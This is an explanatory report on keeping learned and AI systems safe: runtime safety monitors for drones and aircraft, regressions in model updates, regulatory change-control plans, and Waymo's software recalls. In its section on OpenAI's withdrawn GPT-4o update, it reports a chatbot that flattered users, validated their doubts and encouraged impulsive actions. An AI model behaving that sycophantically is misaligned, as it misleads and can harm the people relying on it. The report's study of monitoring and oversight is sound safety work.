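| Older adaptive barriers | 53% | 6 cm |
| Neural barrier, first trained on 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Neural barrier, first trained on 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |

These are averages over five trials, and 0.38 percent of a 150-second flight is about 0.6 seconds. The new barrier was much safer than the older adaptive ones, but the cautious barrier was safer still, so the benefit of learning was room to manoeuvre. The version trained on four seconds of data started learning too early and took the drone about 12 centimetres inside the limit, further than any of the others.

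In simulation the neural barrier had no violations, even though it used a margin meant to cover only 60 percent of errors. Its guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and only if the disturbance changes smoothly enough. A monitor that contains a neural network also lacks the simplicity that made Simplex attractive.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The monitor with the longest operational record supervises human pilots, whose behaviour nobody can verify either. This monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), compares an F-16's predicted path with a map of the terrain. It takes over only after an alert pilot would have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). It then rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

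Popular Science reported two cases in which pilots lost consciousness in hard turns or similar manoeuvres. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such accidents. It counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped create the system and so have an interest in its success, but a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it. The US Navy is about to install the system on two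 of its own jets, according to Aviation Week.

Auto GCAS took decades to develop, largely because of false alarms. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified false alarms as the main weakness of earlier warning systems, which pilots quickly learned to ignore. Auto GCAS must therefore do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. According to the FAA VAIL project, the system does nothing unless it can establish both that there is a danger and that acting would help.

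That is a sensible default for a trained pilot, who is usually right and could be endangered by an unexpected pull-up. With an unproven neural network, it is usually better to switch to the safe controller when in doubt.

### AI pilots on test aircraft

The X-62 has a monitor of that stricter kind, which the US Air Force first proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force kept this system unchanged when it let machine-learning models fly the aircraft from late 2022. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, rated every test low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

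Within a year, the models flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that a fixed monitor lets developers change a learned controller quickly, but weaker evidence about learning in flight, because the team made those changes itself. The safety trips also depended on a human pilot with enough height to recover.

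*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports a later test, the first flight of a standard F-16 with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62 has also used infrared data to steer itself into position to intercept another aircraft.

### What the monitor depends on

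A monitor's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If rain halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s² and the monitor assumes a dry road, intervening at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. Always assuming a wet road would prevent the collision, but the monitor would then intervene at 90 metres even on dry days.

The monitor's model is usually fixed, so drift affects it too. This is a problem for adaptive flight control because damage to an aircraft makes the model wrong just when adaptation would be most useful.

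*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists incomplete models and uncertain perception among the reasons learned controllers need a monitor. Both problems also affect the monitor. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network as the controller, it will not brake for a pedestrian the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore extends the design from control to perception.

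Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that safety proofs often assume every calculation finishes on time, which a busy computer cannot always achieve. If the car's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and misses three checks in a row, the car travels another 6 metres. Xu and colleagues propose calculating how far such delays can push a machine off course, so that engineers can allow for them.

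Finally, the safe controller needs a safe state it can reach. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. The X-62's backup turn needs empty airspace, and locking an exoskeleton's joints might make its wearer fall.

### Hitting the ground and accusing the wrong person

Ground avoidance is a good task for a monitor because instruments can measure height and speed, and the monitor can use physics to predict where the aircraft will be in a few seconds. Danger usually develops slowly enough for the monitor to act, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

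A system that names a suspect from a photograph offers none of these advantages. No sensor measures whether the person is innocent. To detect a wrong match, a monitor would have to identify the person in the photograph, which is the system's own task. The system also returns a name in a single step rather than approaching a limit gradually. Withholding every uncertain name would avoid some false accusations but might leave an offender free.

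A monitor can check what it can measure, such as whether a photograph is too blurred or a match score too low, but a wrong match can have a sharp photograph and a high score. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that manage cloud computers. Shields for physical controllers usually enforce formal limits on a machine's state, whereas the paper's checks look for mistakes of meaning. These checks can make such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, and they depend on how well the checkers are calibrated.

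## How are changes to an approved system kept under control?

A safety monitor cannot catch a wrong diagnosis or a wrong name, so users depend on the tests each version passes before release. Those tests often compare average accuracy, but a new version can have a higher average and still fail in cases the old one handled.

### A more accurate version that does more harm

Suppose a hospital tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent.

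| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update fixes 500 mistakes and creates 300 new ones. Researchers call these new mistakes negative flips and measure them in several ways. Here they are 3 percent of all cases and 3.3 percent of the cases that the old version got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the number of negative flips by the new version's total errors, which gives 37.5 percent here.

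Whether this does harm depends on which mistakes the model's users catch. Suppose the staff know the old version's weak spots, such as blurred scans, and catch 800 of its 1,000 mistakes. The other 200 reach patients. The update leaves 500 of the old mistakes, and if it fixes familiar and unfamiliar ones in equal proportion, the staff catch 400 of those. But they miss the 300 new mistakes, because they have no reason to double-check cases that the old version always got right. Now 400 mistakes reach patients, twice as many as before. With these error counts, the update increases harm whenever the staff were catching more than 40 percent of the old mistakes. The staff will eventually learn the new weak spots, unless another update arrives first.

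Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Volunteers on a simulated production line decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation for each object, and gradually learned which kinds it got wrong. When the researchers switched to a more accurate AI that made mistakes on other kinds of object, the volunteers' results could get worse. The researchers proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The score in the hospital example is 96.7 percent.

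Software can also depend on how a model behaves. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Positive-Congruent Training* that new mistakes by an updated model can break programs that process its output, and that developers therefore update trained models only occasionally, even though researchers keep publishing better ones.

### How often updates break things

Retraining changes which cases a model gets wrong even when nothing else changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3 percent accurate on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of the pictures. If half of the disagreements go each way, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on about 5.2 percent of the pictures without improving overall accuracy. These new errors, on cases the old model got right, are called negative flips.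 Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still produced a negative flip rate of about 3 percent.

A less accurate model has more room for negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with what chance would produce:

relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − e_old) · e_new)

Here e_old and e_new are the two versions' error rates. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the relative rate would be 1. In the hospital example, unrelated mistakes would produce 720 negative flips, so the relative rate is 300/720, or 0.42. In one of the researchers' experiments, retraining the same network on the same data gave a relative rate of 0.30.

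Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined updates to small open models from four families. In the five updates studied most closely, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on a set of programming problems, each new version failed at least 8 percent of the problems its predecessor had solved (10 to 17 problems).

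Some of the new mistakes were on easy questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer in the test's key, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question was about the income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen3 answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday's classes instead of five. The researchers picked these examples afterwards as illustrations. They also ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, so the newest models may not make such simple mistakes.

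An update can also make a model less resistant to deliberately altered inputs, and average accuracy on ordinary inputs does not measure this. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses robustness negative flips.

### Preventing and finding negative flips

Developers can train the new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their method focal distillation. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

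loss = usual loss + λ · Σ (α + β · r) · D

For each training example, D measures how far the new version's output is from the old version's, and r is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. A larger β puts more weight on the examples the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of the whole penalty. The table shows results on ImageNet, where the old version's error rate was 30.2 percent, or 26.1 percent for the group of networks.

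| Training method | Error rate of new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on examples the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Average of a group of networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. The group of networks did better on both measures, but had about 16 times as many parameters to store and run. Simply giving more weight to the examples the old version got right is less dependable. On a second collection, of plant and animal photographs, it raised negative flips from 7.8 to 11.1 percent.

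Both versions in these experiments learned from the same data. After concept drift, some answers that the old version got right become wrong, and penalizing the new version for departing from them would slow it in learning the new correct answers.

Sheng and Lu tried instead to predict which answers an update would turn from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice test, low confidence in the new version's answer was a good warning among questions that the old version had answered correctly, with discrimination of 0.82 to 0.85. In use, nobody knows in advance which questions those are. Over all questions, discrimination fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. On harder mathematics and programming problems, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text often helped, but no signal worked best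 for every task and update.

Even a fairly good predictor may not help much. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version, but only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the hospital example, a predictor that finds 30 percent of the 300 new mistakes allows the old version to correct 90 of them. If it also flags 30 percent of the 500 fixes, because the two versions differ on those too, the old version replaces 150 correct answers with wrong ones.

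A more dependable method is to run both versions on the same recent cases before release, while acting only on the old version's answers. If the question is yes or no, the versions disagree on exactly the 800 cases whose answers changed, so experts can find all the negative flips by checking those instead of all 10,000. They can also see whether the flips have something in common, such as one scanner or one group of patients.

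### Ten small steps down

Makers often have to show only that a new version is not much worse than the current one. If each update may lose up to one percentage point, a model that starts at 90 percent can fall to 80 percent over ten updates while passing every test. Drug researchers use the term biocreep for the same decline across a series of new drugs, each slightly less effective than the one it was tested against.

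Comparing every update with the original version stops the decline at 89 percent, but it also allows a model that has improved to 95 percent to fall back to 89 in one update. Comparing with the best version so far prevents this. However, the best score is usually partly due to luck, so an equally good successor may fail the comparison.

When a maker submits many updates, a harmful one may also pass by chance. If each harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Larger tests help, but they can require thousands of cases. Suppose two equally accurate versions differ on 8 percent of cases. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new one is less than one percentage point worse, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false pass, a maker needs about 5,000 test cases. A maker with only 500 may ask for a wider margin,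 which lets accuracy decline faster over successive updates.

*Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) treats a maker's updates as one long series of statistical tests and limits bad approvals across the whole series. A simple scheme might allow a total risk of 5 percent, assigning 2.5 percentage points to the first update, 1.25 to the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 percent, but each later update must pass a stricter test. The paper uses more flexible schemes in which a successful update can restore some of the allowed risk.

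In their simulations, policies without such a limit regularly led to biocreep. Their own policies controlled the rate of bad approvals and still accepted most useful updates. However, the guarantees assume that the patient population and the data source stay the same, and a changing population is the main reason to update a medical model.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

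In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that its standard evaluations of a model update looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement, and it released the update based on the evaluation and trial results.

OpenAI's explanation is that several changes had each looked beneficial but went wrong in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal weakened another that had limited flattery. The trial then measured much the same thing as the new signal, whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely to expose the fault.

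A larger trial would have helped only if it had measured something different. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. Restoring the old version took only about a day, because OpenAI still had it and ran the model on its own servers. No regulator had to approve the update or its withdrawal.

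### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or warns of an emergency. A maker who significantly changes such a device normally has to apply again. In 2022 Congress created an alternative in which the FDA reviews a plan for future changes together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

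In an example the FDA has long used, an intensive-care alarm monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Its maker wants to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

In the description, the maker explains this change and the performance it should reach. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a law firm's commentary on an earlier final version of the guidance, notes that the FDA wants only a limited number of changes in a plan, each specific enough to test. The maker also has to explain what users will need to do and whether the change will take effect manually or automatically.

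The methods cover data, retraining, testing and release. The test data must be independent of the training data and come from several sites that represent the intended patients. The maker sets the pass criteria beforehand and commits to recording any failure. If it cannot resolve the failure, it must not release the change.

In the assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This kind of review addresses the problem OpenAI described, in which several improvements do harm when combined.

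With such a plan, the maker of the alarm can release a retrained version that meets the plan's pass marks. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies 15 minutes before they begin, the maker may not advertise or use the device for this, even if the predictions are accurate, because the plan covered only detecting emergencies as they start. Doctors would use an early warning differently, and nobody has reviewed that use. The maker has to submit a new application. Going beyond the plan without authorisation risks enforcement action, which can include seizure of the device.

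The protection a plan offers depends on its pass marks. If every version must detect at least 90 percent of emergencies, ten updates cannot gradually lower the figure to 80 percent. A pass mark set only relative to the current version allows that decline, because small losses can add up. Neither kind of pass mark limits negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. To limit them, a maker could also require each new version to detect, for example, at least 99 percent of the test emergencies that the old one detected.

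Most AI-enabled devices on the US market still have no change plan, and nearly all of them are fixed models. The FDA asks whether changes take effect automatically, which leaves room for devices that update themselves. But an update that must first pass tests on independent data from several hospitals is a periodic update, even if the device starts it.

### Aviation

The FAA has no equivalent of a plan that replaces later reviews, so every new version needs its own safety assurance. The agency wants methods proportional to the change, so that a small revision would not require repeating all the original work. Between updates, the maker monitors the system under the same continuing safety programme that covers the rest of the aircraft. If the aircraft begins to meet conditions outside the range the maker originally considered, the maker and the FAA handle this as they would for conventional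 equipment.

The FAA thinks systems that learn in flight may need new regulations. It plans to gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects before moving to more critical uses.

EASA's stricter guidance of March 2024 covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them, and excludes those that learn online. It also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For airborne systems, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D or below.

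In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a newer draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to operations with no human present. Neither of these requires a model to learn in service.

Binding rules are less developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on 120magl, a website for drone pilots. According to the same article, a second proposal is expected to adapt the specifications to particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic management. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

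In both the United States and Europe, an airline cannot expect approval for a system that learns in flight. EASA excludes such systems from its published guidance, while the FAA has outlined what an approval might involve.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines AI systems to include those that may adapt once they are in use. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, employment and policing.

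Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that the system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. For example, the provider would have to prevent the feedback loop in the sepsis model that learns from patients whom its own alerts saved.

Article 43 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be assessed before it goes on the market and again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment and its technical documentation. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that the Act explicitly applies it to in-service learning.

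The FDA reviews every change plan. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems, and authorities can inspect the documents later. Medical devices that need an outside assessor under EU device law are an exception. For a self-assessed system, the same company may therefore decide which changes to allow, how to test them and whether they passed.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Aircraft follow a separate route, through EASA's specifications.

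### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military use. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on unpredictable ones, meaning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on where and when armed forces may use the rest and what they may use them against.

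A weapon that learned in service would be especially hard to reconcile with this position. Many states have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, and the review applies to the weapon as it was when reviewed. A commander also has to judge before an attack whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Opponents of a treaty, including the United States and Russia, argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. A ban on unpredictability would also have to define the term. Predictability depends partly on who is predicting, so two governments could disagree about whether the same weapon is predictable.

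UN talks in Geneva, which began in 2014, have produced draft text but no treaty. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution to continue work on the issue. The Geneva group's mandate runs to the end of 2026.

### Too slow or too lenient?

Critics of these rules make two opposite complaints. One is that slow approval keeps flawed systems in service. At the children's hospital in Perth, for example, bed forecasts were clearly less accurate when the system was retrained yearly rather than monthly. If every retraining had to wait a year for approval, the less accurate forecasts would affect patients and staff even though the hospital had a better version ready.

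Uncertainty about the rules adds to the delay. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, warns that regulators, companies and researchers are each developing their own methods, which may raise costs and delay useful technology. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. That report appeared in June 2026, almost two years after the work it describes ended.

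Change plans address part of this complaint, because a maker with a good plan can retrain as soon as its tests allow. They do not help with changes that nobody foresaw, which is a serious limit when a new disease or an unfamiliar fault makes an update necessary. A maker also cannot introduce a plan through the FDA's abbreviated review for changes to existing devices, although it can revise one that way. Baumhardt regrets this restriction.

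The other complaint is that regulators approve versions they have never seen. Under a change plan, the FDA examines the method once, and the maker tests each later version itself. Baumhardt explains that a failed test does not necessarily block a release. The maker may test again if it can resolve the failure or traces it to a cause outside the plan. This is reasonable when a loose cable caused the failure, but repeated tests also give a bad version more chances to pass. A version with a 10 percent chance of passing by luck has a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

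The South African paper adds that guidance for the period after release remains vague, or leaves the work to developers and operators. This weakness matters more than who runs the tests before release. OpenAI's extensive evaluations missed the problem, which users noticed within days, and a regulator repeating those evaluations would have missed it too.

Faster approval matters most where drift is quick and a bad update is easy to detect and reverse, as with a forecast of hospital beds. For a model that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, mistakes are hard to see or impossible to undo, and stricter approval matters most in such cases.

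Hospitals cannot yet rely on public records to learn how well an updated device performs. The details the FDA recommends publishing include the planned changes, tests and pass marks, but not the results of each later update. To find out what an update will change for its own patients, a hospital has to run the old and new versions side by side and examine the cases where they disagree.

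## What do driverless cars show about software that keeps changing?

Driverless taxis get new software several times a year. Their operators must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, so outsiders can see some of what an update fixes and breaks. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas.

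### How a fleet learns

Waymo's cars record what they meet on the road, and staff look for events that went badly or seemed unusual. Engineers use these events to retrain the learned models, such as those that predict what other road users will do, or to change other parts of the software. They test the new version offline, doing much of the testing in simulation, and decide whether it meets the company's criteria for release. Waymo then sends it to the fleet in stages until every car has it.

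A driverless car's models stay fixed during a trip. A car that handles a strange junction badly on Monday will do much the same on Tuesday, unless a periodic update has installed a new version overnight. The whole fleet may then handle the junction differently. Waymo can react faster, without retraining, by changing the cars' maps or keeping the cars off certain roads in certain weather. A car can also send a question to a remote human agent, but the answer doesn't change its models.

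### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
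| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The driverless cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate in the last row to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

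Other choices matter more. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it represents average driving in these cities, and a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. It also does not adjust for the time of day and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since had some of its worst trouble.

The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. At intersections, there were 15 compared with 404 expected. One likely reason is that software can do little about another driver hitting the driverless car from behind.

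Waymo did this analysis itself. Journals have peer-reviewed the method, and anyone can check the crash counts against the reports filed with NHTSA, but the mileage figure comes from Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest cars. Outsiders have examined the work more than they have repeated it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand and the worst crashes are rare.

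### How many miles are enough?

If deaths occur at random at a rate of p per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−pn). A record without deaths rules out a rate of p or more, with 95 percent confidence, once that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

A common figure for American drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do better, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 578 million. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death.

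Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but those miles come from many versions of the software, and the formula assumes that one rate applied throughout.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected after fewer miles. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo had about three in 271 million miles, which puts the 95 percent upper limit at 0.029 per million, still 86 percent below the human rate. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

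### How much of the old evidence still counts?

Between April and June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week. A version that stays in use for eight weeks therefore covers about 32 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the upper limit on its death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. Waymo will have replaced the version long before anyone can show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

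Injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a large change. At its average rate, Waymo should have about 21 of them in eight weeks, and a software version that doubled the rate would almost certainly stand out. But an ordinary statistical test would miss a 20 percent rise nearly four times in five.

Each new version must therefore borrow evidence from its predecessors. Engineers could give old miles less weight, for example by counting each as half a mile, but crash data from the old version can't tell them the right fraction. That depends on what the update changed. Comparing the two versions directly gives a limit:

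new death rate ≤ old death rate + d · h

Here d is how often per mile the new version acts differently from the old one, and h is the chance that the new action leads to a death. If the versions differ once every 1,000 miles and one difference in a million is fatal, the update adds at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If one in 10,000 is fatal, it may add as many as 10, about nine times the human rate. Engineers can estimate d by running the new version on recorded drives. Estimating h is harder because a recording does not show how other drivers would have reacted to a different move, so a simulation has to rely on assumptions about their reactions.

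Waymo approves releases using a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether this approval process works. Evidence from one version then carries over to the next because the same process approved both, much as the FAA would have to assess a learning system by its learning process. Carrying evidence over in this way is reasonable for the kinds of fault the approval process catches.

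### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for these buses, but then drove on too early.

An update had caused this. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already contained features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the stopped car was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. Engineers who checked only what they had changed would have had no reason to retest those features, which had not caused this problem in earlier versions.

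Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. On the same date, a car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. A news report about the Atlanta car prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided on an urgent fix outside its usual release schedule. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and of no collisions. It filed the formal recall in December, after the cars had the new software.

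The fix's success is disputed. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, after the company said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, mentioned 19 documented incidents in an email to Waymo, along with the district's request that the cars stay off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature.

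In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may still have helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, the period since then is longer, and the fleet has grown. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the rates before and after the update. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI failures, quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations for such incidents since March.

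At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. So Waymo may be right that people do no better, but retraining the car alone would not correct a mistake like this one.

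Eleven days later, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it may go. So many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some cars were blocking one another.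 To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The number of agents needed on an ordinary day is a poor guide to the number needed in such an event. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two agents can handle that. If a power cut makes each car send six questions an hour, the company needs 100 agents.

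Residents posted pictures of the stopped cars the same day, so this failure came to light without an investigation. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Within three days, Waymo had announced an update for the whole fleet that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Only another large power cut can fully test it. The update shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the software, although the software had been too quick to proceed at the school buses.

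### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. The same day, Waymo restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 cars at times and places where they might meet a flooded higher-speed road. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

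Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on the second day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

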